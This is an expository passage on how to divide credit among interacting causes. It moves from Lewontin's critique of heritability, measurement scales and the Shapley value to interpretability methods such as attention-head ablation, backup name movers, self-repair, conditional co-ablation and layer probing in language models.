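Suppose the two genotypes are equally common in each environment. The share of the variance in height that genotype accounts for then depends on how many plants grow in the warm environment, even though the plants' biology stays the same. If every plant grows in the cool environment, genotype accounts for all of the variance. If one plant in ten grows in the warm one, it accounts for 26%. If half of them do, it accounts for none, because both genotypes then average 25 cm.

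Lewontin also shows that removing a source of variation can increase the total variance. With half the plants in each environment, the variance in the table is 125. A grower who keeps only genotype 2 eliminates all genetic variation, but the variance rises to 225 because this genotype is more sensitive to temperature. A cause's share of the variance is therefore a poor predictor of what would happen if the cause were removed.

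The paper's practical aim was to correct a common misreading of heritability, the share of a trait's variance associated with genetic differences. In the 1960s, the psychologist Arthur Jensen had argued from the high heritability of IQ scores that schooling could do little about inequality. Lewontin replied that even a trait with a heritability of 100% can have a simple environmental remedy, and pointed to inherited metabolic diseases that doctors can treat.

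Egeland's *Heritability and Etiology* (2023) illustrates the same difficulty with a thought experiment by Christopher Jencks and colleagues. In an imaginary society, schools refuse to teach children with red hair, who then do badly in tests of academic ability. Hair colour and discrimination are perfectly complementary, since the gap in scores requires both. If every school discriminates, discrimination doesn't vary, so the genes for red hair account for the whole gap, even though ending the discrimination would remove it.

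Lewontin makes an exception for additive causes. If the causes are additive, the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment, so a finding from one population carries over to others. Strictly, the differences carry over but the variance shares may not. In Northcott's additive corn table, for example, fertiliser would account for none of the variance if the farmer used only one brand. Lewontin also warns against inferring additivity from a small measured interaction, because a study that covers a narrow range of environments can miss most of the interaction. To show what a wider range can reveal, he plots the survival of fruit fly larvae with different genotypes at three temperatures. Many of the lines cross, so the genotype that survives best at one temperature is not the best at another.

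He concluded that researchers should "stop the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities". Egeland thinks this goes too far. One of his replies is that a causal finding can be local and still be causal. We can know that eating a lot of sugar contributes to diabetes in ordinary conditions without having studied it under every possible condition. How far a variance share carries over to other populations is an empirical question, and Egeland cites similar findings for general intelligence in several countries. He also denies that causal knowledge requires knowing the mechanism. We know that an extra copy of chromosome 21 lowers IQ, even though much of the process remains unclear.

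These are good replies to the claim that variance shares contain no causal information, but they give less support to the idea of a correct share. Egeland agrees that nobody can divide one person's trait between genes and environment. His main argument also sets aside large interactions and large correlations between genes and environment, which are the conditions that make the shares unstable. He defends only the inference that if a share is nonzero, some genetic effect probably exists.

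Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects instead that Lewontin's examples blur the line between an effect of genotype or location, which is a difference in average outcomes, and a measurable factor, such as a particular gene. In Taylor's view, this hides how hard it is to get from one to the other.

### Points or ratios

Whether two causes interact can depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose a machine fails in 40% of trials and each of two safeguards halves the failure rate. The first safeguard reduces it from 40% to 20% and the second from 20% to 10%, so sequential credit gives them 20 and 10 percentage points. Reversing the order reverses the credit. On a ratio scale the safeguards don't interact, because each halves the rate with or without the other. In percentage points they are redundant, because each would remove 20 points alone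 but together they remove only 30, an interaction of 30 − 20 − 20 = −10.

On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios count as equal amounts. Each measure halves the failure rate whether or not the other is in place, so the interaction is zero and the two get equal credit in either order. The increase in the rectangle's area can also be divided between width and height, because the logarithm of the area is the sum of their logarithms. The width doubles while the height grows by two thirds, so width gets 58% of the logarithmic increase.

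Changing the scale can even reverse the sign of an interaction. In percentage points, smoking and asbestos are strongly complementary, so each adds more to the risk of lung cancer when the other is present. In ratios, they are slightly redundant. Smoking multiplies the risk by 7.9 in people who don't work with asbestos and by 6.7 in people who do. If the two effects multiplied, smokers who work with asbestos would have a risk of 5.3%, but the actual figure is 4.51%.

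The purpose of the analysis can sometimes decide between scales. A health service needs to know how many people are affected, which differences in percentage points show. Smoking adds 384 cases per 10,000 asbestos workers and 83 per 10,000 others. Ratios may describe the mechanism better if, for instance, two safety checks each catch half of the failures that reach them. Even then, a company that pays for each failure saves twice as much from the first check it installs as from the second.

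Some interactions remain on every scale, because changing the scale can stretch or compress the values but can't reorder them. If each of two shots would kill the victim by itself, the second adds nothing on any scale. Lewontin's crossing lines also cross on every scale. A logarithmic scale has the further limit that it can't represent a failure rate of zero.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley published his solution in 1953 for a problem in game theory, in which players cooperate and must divide what they win. To apply it here, treat the causes as players and v(S) − v(none) as the winnings of the set S. For n causes, the credit of cause A is

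credit of A = sum, over every set S that leaves out A, of [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with A) − v(S)]

where s is the number of causes in S, and s! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to s, with 0! equal to 1. The second bracket is what A adds to the causes in S. The first is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly those causes come before A. With three causes, it is 1/3 when A comes first, 1/6 for each of the two cases in which one other cause precedes it, and 1/3 when A comes last. With two causes, both fractions are 1/2, so the formula reduces to the mean of first-in and last-in credit.

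Averaging looks like a mere compromise, but the Shapley value also follows from a short list of rules. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, lists the usual four:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole.
- Symmetry: causes that the values cannot tell apart get equal shares.
- Null player: a cause that never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: if one effect is the sum of two others, a cause's share of it is the sum of its shares of those two.

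Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gets by with three, because its version of efficiency already leaves nothing for null players.

With two causes, the total effect is the sum of A's first-in credit, B's first-in credit and the interaction, and each part can be treated as a separate effect. B adds nothing to the first part, so A gets all of it, and likewise B gets all of the second. The interaction appears only when both causes are present, so by symmetry each gets half of it. By additivity, A's total credit is its first-in credit plus half of the interaction, which equals the mean of its first-in and last-in credits.

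The last use of symmetry is the step most open to doubt. Two causes, such as a brick and a bucket of mortar, can be interchangeable in the values but different in every other way. Additivity is also less obvious than it looks, because someone who cares about one effect may see no reason to require consistency with others. Neyman reduces this worry by proving that the rules need to apply only to the effect in question and to effects built from its parts.

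Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, replaces additivity and the null player rule with strong monotonicity. Under this condition, a cause's share must not fall when circumstances change if the cause still adds at least as much as before to every possible set of other causes. Young proves that the Shapley value is the only method that satisfies strong monotonicity together with efficiency (the shares sum to the total effect) and symmetry (interchangeable causes get equal shares). Any other efficient and symmetric method must therefore sometimes reduce a cause's share even though the cause adds no less than before.

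That is a strong argument for someone who needs a complete division, but it doesn't show that anyone needs one. Northcott's definition of causal strength works without a complete division. In *Inequality decomposition values*, Chantreuil and Trannoy (2013) describe a similar conflict between marginality and efficiency when economists divide income inequality among sources of income.

### Averaging R² over orders

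In regression, the same average is named after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, who proposed it in a 1980 textbook. Their method averages each predictor's sequential contribution to R² over every order. The two predictors of exam marks discussed above, which got 0.36 or 0.04 depending on the order, would get 0.20 each. Grömping, in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, found that researchers in several fields had reinvented the method under different names. One obstacle to using it was the amount of computation. Ten predictors have about 3.6 million orders, although an analyst needs only the R² values for the 1,024 different sets of predictors.

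If parental encouragement has a correlation of 0.8 with study time and 0.48 with exam marks, and study time has a correlation of 0.6 with marks, then study time alone gives an R² of 0.36, and adding encouragement does not improve it. But encouragement gets 0.23 if it is entered first. The Lindeman–Merenda–Gold method therefore gives it about 0.115, or 32% of the total, even though its coefficient in the full regression is zero.

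Some statisticians regard this as a defect. Barry Feldman designed an alternative, the proportional marginal variance decomposition, which also averages over orders but gives them unequal weights calculated from the data. It always gives zero credit to a predictor with a zero coefficient. Grömping answers that a zero coefficient can have more than one causal explanation. If parents' encouragement makes children study, and studying raises their marks, then encouragement deserves credit. It deserves none if parents merely encourage children who already study. Because the correlations are the same in both cases, Feldman's method gives encouragement no credit in both and the older method gives it 32% in both, so each method is wrong in one case.

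Grömping prefers the equal-weight average when the purpose is causal and the causal structure is unknown, because it is a compromise between the explanations. In her simulations, its estimates usually varied less from sample to sample than Feldman's when the predictors were positively correlated. She warns that an intervention can change the correlations among the predictors as well as the predictor it targets, so a predictor's large share of R² is only a rough guide to whether intervening on it would work.

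When the causal order is known, the analyst can use an asymmetric version of the Shapley value, which averages only over the orders that put causes before their effects. If encouragement leads to study, one order remains, and encouragement gets 0.23 and study time 0.13. If study leads to encouragement, study time gets 0.36 and encouragement gets nothing. If there are three causes, and all that is known is that A influences B and C, two of the six orders remain. The shares still add up to the whole, but by design the method no longer satisfies the Shapley value's symmetry condition.

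A causal order is more than an order in time. Suppose that gas leaks into a kitchen and an hour later a spark from a light switch ignites it. The explosion needs both, so adding the leak first gives the spark all the credit. But the leak did not produce the spark, and the fact that it happened earlier is no reason to give it no credit. All of these averages also assume that v(S) depends only on which causes are present, not on the order in which they arrived.

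### What an average leaves out

The main objection to the Shapley value is that it is not the answer to any single what-if question. Smoking adds 3.84 points of risk for an asbestos worker and 0.83 for an office worker, so the Shapley value of 2.335 is the wrong figure for either worker who wants to know how much smoking adds to their own risk.

Its defenders can reply that it has a definite meaning. With two causes, it is the average difference that smoking makes if a coin toss decides whether each person also works with asbestos. With more causes, the analyst would first draw a probability at random between 0 and 1, then include each of the other causes with that probability. Real causes are seldom assigned this way. The average may be a reasonable summary for someone who knows nothing about the other causes present, but it is a poor one for someone who does.

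A cause can also affect the outcome and still get an average credit of zero. Suppose a staircase light is off and has a switch at each end. Flipping either switch turns the light on, but flipping both leaves it off. Each flip has a first-in credit of 1 and a last-in credit of −1, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is zero. A switch that was not connected to the light would have the same Shapley value.

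Another objection is that the shares depend on how the analyst groups the causes. Suppose that any one of three texts is enough to teach the chatbot to give way under pressure. In each order the first text gets all the credit, and each text comes first in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the analyst merges two of the texts into one dataset, two causes remain, and each gets 1/2. The third text's share has risen, although neither the text nor the chatbot has changed. Someone who wanted to make that text look less important could instead divide the others into many small files.

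The extra credit arises because the formula splits every interaction equally among the causes that take part in it. Three causes each get a third of their three-way interaction, which is the part of their joint effect that the single causes and the pairs don't account for. If the analyst merges two of the causes, the remaining one gets half of that interaction, so its share changes by one sixth of the interaction. If causes interact only in pairs, merging two of them doesn't change the third one's share.

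Last-in credit does not have this problem. It compares the full set of causes with the set that lacks one of them, so how the analyst has labelled the rest makes no difference. In the example, the third text has a last-in credit of zero before and after the merger.

The Owen value, an extension that Chantreuil and Trannoy apply to income inequality, takes the groups as given. It divides the credit first among the groups and then among the members of each group. If two of the three texts form a group, each of them gets 1/4 and the third text gets 1/2. Merging the two grouped texts into one no longer changes the third text's share. But the third text would have had 1/3 if the analyst had put each text in its own group, so the shares still depend on how the analyst groups the texts. Sometimes the grouping has a practical basis, for example if a developer could remove two of the texts only together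 because they come from the same website.

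## Removing parts of a network one after another

An investigator studying a neural network can switch off one cause, leave everything else in place, and run the same case again, which a court or an epidemiologist cannot do. Credit is still hard to measure, because removing one part changes how the rest of the network behaves, and other parts sometimes take over its function.

### How an ablation works

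Ablating an attention head takes four steps:

1. Run the intact model on a set of prompts and record how well it does.
2. Run it again on the same prompts, but overwrite the head's output with a replacement value.
3. Let the later layers compute as usual from the altered input.
4. Subtract the second result from the first.

The result is usually based on logits, the raw scores a model gives to every possible next word before turning them into probabilities. If the right answer is "Mary" and the plausible wrong answer is "John", the experimenter can track the margin, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

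The method takes its name from the replacement value: zero ablation, mean ablation or, if the value comes from an unrelated prompt, resample ablation.

When an experimenter ablates one head and leaves every other component in place, the drop in performance is that head's last-in credit. This can understate the importance of a head that has a backup. Suppose head A normally writes the answer and head B writes it only when A does not. Ablating either head alone doesn't change performance, because the other still writes the answer, so an experimenter who ablates one head at a time gives both zero credit. If she leaves A ablated and then ablates B, B gets all the credit because performance drops only at the second step.

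As with Holmes and Watson, these scores alone can't show which head normally does the work.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues discovered this problem in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) while studying GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They gave it unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store and John hands a drink to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". The model scored the right name higher than the other 99.3% of the time, with an average margin of 3.56.

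Tracing the network backwards from its output revealed three "name mover" heads that copy a name from earlier in the sentence. Other heads detect that "John" appears twice and steer the name movers' attention away from it.

The team then ablated all three name movers at once to check for duplicates it had missed. The margin fell by only 5%. When the team repeated its search on the ablated network, it found other heads writing the name and called the eight strongest "backup name movers". In the intact network, four of these eight already looked much like name movers, while the other four copied both names or mainly the wrong one.

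The same thing happened with the network's MLPs, the processing units that follow the attention heads in each layer. The model could still do the task after the team ablated any single MLP except the first, but it couldn't do the task at all after they ablated every MLP beyond the first.

Backups also affect how researchers test a circuit, the set of components they hold responsible for a behaviour. One test is to ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the network still performs the task. But if the network contains two parallel circuits and either one is enough, a researcher who has found only one will see full performance and may conclude that her circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole network and compares the results. If the researcher removes the one circuit she knows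 about, she would expect the task to fail, but the network still performs it using the other circuit.

A circuit without the backups came within 0.1 of the whole network's margin, but it failed the completeness test when the team removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. The full circuit of 26 heads, including the backups, did well on those removals. But when the team searched for the most damaging sets to remove, they found some for which the circuit and the network differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. So GPT-2 small contained further redundancy that the study had not mapped.

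To show that each of the 26 heads belonged in the circuit, the team usually removed the other heads in its class first and then measured the head's effect. Measured this way, every head changed the margin by at least 1% of its original value. Redundant heads get more credit from this method than from an ordinary ablation, which removes a head while the others are still in place.

### How much a network repairs

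In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind found similar behaviour in whole layers. When they ablated one layer of attention heads, a later layer appeared to take over its function. They named the effect after the mythical snake that grows new heads when one is cut off.

Removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention, and their study used a single dataset. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) instead ablated individual heads on a broad sample of text like the models' training data. They compared each head's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct next word, with the change in that logit after the head was ablated. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the remaining 0.3, which is the self-repair.

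Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after removing many late-layer heads across several families of models. The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied so much that they declined to give an overall percentage. With the same head removed, a model might recover almost none of the lost performance on one word and more than all of it on another, where it did better without the head.

Some of the repair comes from normalisation, without any other component changing what it does. Before computing its logits, a model divides its internal activity by a number that reflects the activity's overall size. Removing a head usually makes this number smaller, which scales up everything that remains. Suppose the correct word has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the smaller divisor scales up the rest by 2%. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5.

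Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation contributes around 30%, a figure they treat as rough. They calculated it as a share of the head's direct effect but elsewhere describe it as a share of the self-repair. The two shares are equal only when the repair is complete.

A later component can also seem to compensate for an ablation because it was counteracting the component that was removed. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit, and a later one subtracts 0.7 in response. Ablating the early component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The later component seems to have made up for 70% of the loss, even though it could never have produced the answer by itself.

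Redundancy can also exist inside a single head. A head reads from earlier words according to attention weights that sum to 1. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) describes a head that gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two words carrying the same information. If an experimenter suppresses one of the words, the other gets the full weight and the head's output stays the same. The output changes only if both are suppressed. Edin and colleagues compared joint and separate ablations in real models and found this pattern to be common.

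When head B takes over from head A, it makes sense to ask how to divide the credit between them. But if normalisation hides the loss of A, there is no second head to share the credit with, and A's small last-in credit understates how much A was contributing.

It is unclear why backups exist. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so rewards spare capacity. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads may be able to do the same job, and that the first one to do it signals that the job is done. As evidence, they report that the backup name movers sometimes move names in ordinary text, and that they also start to do so when they receive the input that normally goes to the name movers, which sit in earlier layers. If this is right, a backup is just a later head that does the job when no earlier head has done it. But Rushing and Nanda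 also note that some basic types of head don't seem to have backups, which is evidence against a general rule.

They aren't very worried that self-repair will hinder the search for circuits, because the search only has to separate important heads from unimportant ones. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so a partly hidden effect is often still large enough to notice. This argument is reasonable when the repair is partial, but it doesn't apply to the name movers, whose loss the network compensated for almost completely.

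### Conditional co-ablation

Wang and colleagues found the backups because they removed the name movers and looked again. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turn this into a general procedure. Their measurements on GPT-2 small, where the intact margin was 2.57, show how strongly credit depends on the order of removal:

| Heads ablated | Loss of margin |
|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.28 |
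| Eight backups | 0.30 |
| Both groups | 1.30 |

If an experimenter removes the name movers first, they get credit for 0.28 of the 1.30 (22%) and the backups get credit for 1.02. If she removes the backups first, they get credit for 0.30 and the name movers for 1.00 (77%). The interaction is −0.72. Removing the name movers reduced the margin by 11% here, compared with 5% in the original study, perhaps because Gong and colleagues used zero ablation and a single sentence template.

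The procedure starts from a primary set of heads that the researcher already knows about. For each other head, it

1. measures the effect of ablating that head in the intact network,
2. measures the effect of ablating it when the primary set is already missing, and
3. subtracts the first effect from the second.

It then ranks the heads by this growth. If the effect were simply the loss of margin, the growth would equal the interaction between the head and the primary set, with the sign reversed, so the most redundant heads would come first. Gong and colleagues use a broader measure that doesn't require a right answer. They calculate the variance of the changes in all the words' logits, weighting each word by its probability in the intact model.

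#### Why a dormant backup is invisible

Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant part. Their example reduces to one line:

output = q + (1 − q) × b

Here q is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is missing, and b is the activity of the backup, normally 1. While q is 1, the output is 1 whatever b is, so ablating the backup or changing it slightly has no effect. Faster methods that estimate importance from tiny changes therefore miss the backup too. A head with no connection to the output would give the same results. But when q is 0, the output equals b, so ablating the backup reduces the output from 1 to 0.

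The proof applies to scores computed for each head separately in the intact network. It doesn't rule out finding backups by comparing heads with one another, and one such comparison works well.

#### How well it finds the known backups

The main test used AUC to measure how well a ranking separated the eight documented backups from the rest of the 141 heads outside the primary set. AUC is the probability that the ranking places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5.

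| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0.603 |
| Best score from the intact network | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the name movers, without the subtraction | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Four of the eight backups were in the method's top eight, and about six were in its top 20.

Most of this success comes from using the name movers as a reference rather than from ablation. A gradient method, which estimates effects from tiny changes, reached 0.938 when Gong and colleagues took the same before-and-after difference. They also ranked heads by how closely the size of their output rose and fell with that of the name movers, which reached 0.93 without any ablation.

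The original team identified the backups by removing the name movers, which creates a risk of circularity. Gong and colleagues therefore compiled a second list from the intact network alone, choosing heads that attend to the right name and tend to copy it but contribute little. Conditional co-ablation found these heads with an AUC of 0.983, while single ablation did slightly worse than guessing.

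Another control tested whether any similar damage would expose the backups. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the researchers kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change in output. With these as the primary set, the AUC fell to about 0.40. Holding normalisation fixed raised the AUC to 0.983, so normalisation did not cause the result.

#### Which heads do the work

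Gong and colleagues also measured how much each group of heads wrote directly to the margin, which is the evidence about whose gun fired.

| Direct contribution to the margin | Intact | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

In the intact network, the name movers clearly contribute most to the output favoring the right name, although ablating them reduces performance only slightly. The table shows that the eight backups supply only about half of the compensation. Their contribution rises by 1.11, while that of the other heads rises by 1.17. Part of the 1.17 rise may come from two heads that normally push against the right name and do so less once the name movers are gone.

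To check that the backups' response matters, the researchers ablated the name movers and held the backups at their normal output, which reduced the margin by a further 0.57. Holding the method's top eight heads instead reduced it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. A large loss in this test is weak evidence by itself, because the eight heads picked by the best intact-network score included no documented backup, and holding them lowered the margin by 1.36.

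To test completeness, Gong and colleagues compared how removing the name movers affected the circuit and the whole network. The two effects differed by 0.47 when the circuit had no backups, by 0.24 after they added the method's top eight heads, and by 0.30 for the documented circuit. The gap was smallest, at 0.18, when they instead added the heads with the largest effects after the removal, although ablating those heads matched the effect of ablating the real backups less closely.

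#### Other behaviours and models

The evidence is thinner outside this task. The method's ranking agreed with a direct measurement of repair in 11 of 12 tests on four kinds of head, but the average correlation was only 0.12. Gong and colleagues also tried eight other models with up to 8 billion parameters. No one has documented backups in these models, so the researchers removed four heads that continue repeated sequences, along with ten heads chosen by the method. The loss was between 1.9 and 22 times as large as with ten random heads. Yet a gradient score from the intact network did slightly better on average (6.86 times against 6.70), and single ablation did better on three of the eight models.

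The method also doesn't determine which heads are primary. It measures growth relative to one particular removal, so a head can be a strong backup for one set of heads and irrelevant to another.

### Cumulative ablation curves

Many studies remove components one after another without putting any back. Experimenters rank the attention heads, ablate them in that order, and plot performance against the number removed. For comparison, they also ablate random sets of heads of the same sizes.

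Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) used such curves in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* to test whether the heads that most resemble human brain activity are the ones a model needs. The models had to continue patterns such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. The researchers ranked the heads of 17 language models in several ways and zero-ablated them in order.

| Heads ranked by | Largest loss of accuracy beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
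|---|---|---|
| Estimated contribution to the right answer | 43 points | 12.5% |
| Representation of the abstract pattern | 21 points | 19.5% |
| Similarity to human brain activity | 13 points | 24.5% |

Heads that attend to the odd one out, such as the B in AAABAAA, were less important than average. Removing 30% of all heads in this order left the models 14 points more accurate than removing 30% at random.

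In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) scored the heads in Google's Gemma 3 by whether they combine information from different parts of the network or mainly preserve it. Removing the combining heads first reduced accuracy the most, removing heads in random order reduced it less, and removing the preserving heads first reduced it the least.

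Both results are good evidence that the heads ranked highest in the damaging orders matter more, as a group, than random heads do. Random controls are important because zeroing an eighth of a network's heads would probably disrupt it whichever heads were chosen.

The drop at each step measures a head's effect after all the higher-ranked heads have been removed, so it is not a reliable measure of that head's share. Suppose a model has 100% accuracy. Heads A and B are redundant, and removing both lowers accuracy by 60 points. Removing head C always lowers it by 30 points.

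| Heads removed | Accuracy, order A, B, C | Accuracy, order C, A, B | Average over random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| 2 | 40% | 70% | 60% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

When A is removed first, it appears to contribute nothing and B appears to contribute 60 points. Removing B first would produce exactly the same curve with the credit swapped. A flat stretch in the curve can therefore mean either that a head is useless or that its backup is still there.

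Even the comparison between rankings can depend on how many parts have been removed when the damage is measured. Removing each part on its own would rank C first, because removing A or B alone appears to have no effect. Starting with C does more damage than random removal after one step and less after two, while the order A, B, C does the reverse. Some researchers avoid choosing a step by averaging the loss over all of them, and Edin and colleagues use this score under the name comprehensiveness. Here both orders have an average loss of 50 points, so the score doesn't distinguish between them.

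Averaging the drop in accuracy when a head is removed, over many random removal orders, would estimate that head's Shapley value. The random controls in these studies don't do this, because they record only the accuracy of the whole model.

### The replacement value is a separate choice

The value that replaces a head's output can also change which head gets the credit, even when the order makes no difference. Suppose two heads add to a logit. Head X adds 5 on every prompt. Head Y adds 2 on half of the prompts and nothing on the others. On a prompt where Y is active, the logit is 7, and the losses are:

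| | Ablate X | Ablate Y | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Zero ablation** | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| **Mean ablation** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

X gets most of the credit with zero ablation and none with mean ablation. In both rows, the separate losses add up to the joint loss, so there is no interaction and the order of removal doesn't matter. The credit differs because zero ablation measures everything a head supplies, while mean ablation measures only the part that depends on the particular prompt.

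The prompts used to compute the mean matter too. In the name task, every test sentence repeats a name, so if a head signals the repetition, its average output over those sentences would still contain that signal. Wang and colleagues removed the signal by averaging over sentences with three different names.

Zero ablation can give a helpful head negative credit. Rushing and Nanda zeroed the output of one head in the last attention layer of a small model and found that this could raise the correct word's logit even when the head's direct effect on that word was positive. Only normalisation could have caused this, since no other component came after the head. They therefore recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding normalisation fixed.

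Gong and colleagues repeated their search for the backups with four replacement values. The AUC of single ablation ranged from 0.603 with zeros to 0.753 with means, so the backups looked more important under mean ablation. The AUC of conditional co-ablation stayed between 0.941 and 0.974.

An experimenter can test for the effects of order and baseline by ablating A, B and both together, first with one replacement value and then with another. Credit depends on the order of removal if the joint loss differs from the sum of the separate losses, and on the baseline if the separate losses change with the replacement value. Wang and colleagues found the redundancy between the name movers and their backups with mean ablation, and Gong and colleagues found it with zeros, so it does not depend on one choice of baseline.

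## Whether earlier or later layers get the credit

Layers run in sequence, unlike attention heads in the same layer, which run in parallel. Ablating an earlier layer therefore changes the input to a later one, which makes it hard to tell which of the two produced a behaviour.

Most language models are transformers, whose layers communicate through the residual stream. This is a running total. Each layer reads the current total, computes something from it and adds the result:

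total after the layer = total before it + what the layer computes from that total

The model calculates its logits from the final total. In a real model the total is a long list of numbers for each word, but one number is enough to show the problem. Suppose the total starts at 0 and layer 1 adds 1. Layer 2 adds 2, which is twice the total it receives, so the output is 3.

Zero-ablating layer 1 reduces the output to 0, because layer 2 then receives 0 and adds nothing. Zero-ablating layer 2 instead reduces the output to 1.

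| | Credit of layer 1 | Credit of layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ablating layer 1 first** | 3 | 0 |
| **Ablating layer 2 first** | 1 | 2 |
| **What each layer wrote to the total** | 1 | 2 |
| **Shapley value** | 2 | 1 |

The layers are complementary, with an interaction of 3 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 2. The second and third rows match because ablating layers from last to first leaves no later layer to respond to the change, so each step removes exactly what that layer wrote. The match holds for any number of layers, apart from the effects of normalisation.

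In the exam regression, attendance entered first can get credit for its effect through study time, because students still study even when study time is left out of the model. But layer 1 added first gets no credit for its effect through layer 2, because layer 2 is still ablated and can't respond to layer 1.

### Direct and total effects

A component's direct effect is the change in the model's output when an experimenter replaces only that component's contribution to the final total and keeps every later component's output unchanged. *Successor Heads* (2023) measures it by making the replacement at the end of the model. The total effect also includes the changes this causes in later layers' outputs, and *The Hydra Effect* shows formally that an ordinary ablation measures the total effect. Layer 1 has a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of 2 through layer 2, so its total effect is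 3. Layer 2 has nothing after it, so its direct and total effects are both 2.

Direct effects show which components wrote the answer, while total effects show what the model would lose without a given component. The direct effects here sum to 3, which is the output, but the total effects sum to 5 because both layers get credit for the 2 units that require both.

Self-repair can make a component's total effect smaller than its direct effect, but in real models the total effect can also be larger. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) studies neurons that do little to promote any particular word but change the output through the final normalisation. For some of them, the direct effect is only a small fraction of the total. Randomly chosen neurons showed no significant difference between direct and total effects, so a ranking by direct effect would be adequate for most neurons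 but would rank these far too low.

Splitting a total effect into direct and indirect parts can reintroduce the order problem. In the toy model the two parts add up. But suppose the output appears only when layer 1's own signal and layer 2's response to it are both present. Neither path has an effect alone, so the whole effect is an interaction between them. A "pure" indirect effect excludes this interaction, and a "total" indirect effect includes it. According to *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022), researchers have used the name "natural indirect effect" for both. The problem could arise anywhere in a transformer because the residual stream gives every component a path around it, as *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) points out.

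### Probing each layer

Researchers can also test which layers contain information about a property, such as a word's part of speech. They train a probe, a small classifier, to predict the property from a layer's activations (the numbers the network computes there), without changing the network. The value v(S) is then the score of a probe trained on the activations of the layers in S, so layers get credit for the information they provide to the probe rather than for their effect on the network's behaviour.

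An influential early example is *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019), which studied Google's language model BERT. The first probe saw only the input vectors, which represent words without their context. The next also saw layer 1, the next also layer 2, and so on. Each layer's credit was its gain over all earlier layers:

credit of layer n = score with layers 0 to n − score with layers 0 to n − 1

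Layer 0 is the input. Like a Type I sum of squares, this rule credits the earlier layer with anything two layers share. Tenney and colleagues summarised each task by averaging the layer numbers, weighted by their credit, and called the result the expected layer.

For example, if the probe scores 80 with the input alone, 88 with layer 1 added and 90 with layer 2 added, layer 1 gets 8 points of credit and layer 2 gets 2, so the expected layer is (1 × 8 + 2 × 2) / 10 = 1.2. If layer 2 retains everything in layer 1, adding layer 2 first gives it all 10 points, for an expected layer of 2. The forward order is natural for finding when information first becomes readable, since each layer can draw only on those before it.

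By this measure, BERT identified parts of speech earliest, then grammatical structure, then who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. A second measure used a single probe that saw all the layers and learned how much weight to give each. In the 24-layer version of BERT, the cumulative credits for many tasks were highest in layers 1 to 7, but the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that the probe can classify many easy cases from shallow clues in the early layers but needs later layers for harder ones.

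The choice of test examples also affects which task has the lower expected layer. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, compared examples that required the model to connect words over similar distances. Finding grammatical dependencies had a lower expected layer than recognising names at every range of distances, but the ranking reversed if all the dependencies were long and all the names short. By varying the mix of distances, they could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks. As with Lewontin's shares of variance, the result depends on the population as well as the mechanism.

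### What a layer adds to the input

Another common method subtracts the score of a probe on the input vector from the score of a probe on a deeper layer. This can penalise a layer for not repeating what the input already contains. Suppose the input vector is enough to identify the part of speech of 90% of words, and a deeper layer encodes it only for the other 10%, which are words like "book" that can be a noun or a verb. Ignoring lucky guesses, the layer scores 10 − 90 = −80 points, although it contains the information the input lacks.

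Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give the probe both sources instead:

credit of the layer = score with the input vector and the layer − score with the input vector alone

The layer now gets 100 − 90 = 10 points, its last-in credit. Tenney's rule would also subtract whatever the layers in between contain.

In ELMo, an older language model, part-of-speech information fell from 0.20 bits in the first layer above the input to 0.16 in the second when measured with the usual subtraction, but only from 0.22 to 0.20 with conditional probing. In the 12-layer model RoBERTa, part-of-speech information that the input lacked persisted into deep layers, and only what the input already contained faded. Hewitt and colleagues found that conditioning on the input did not change the trend for names or sentiment.

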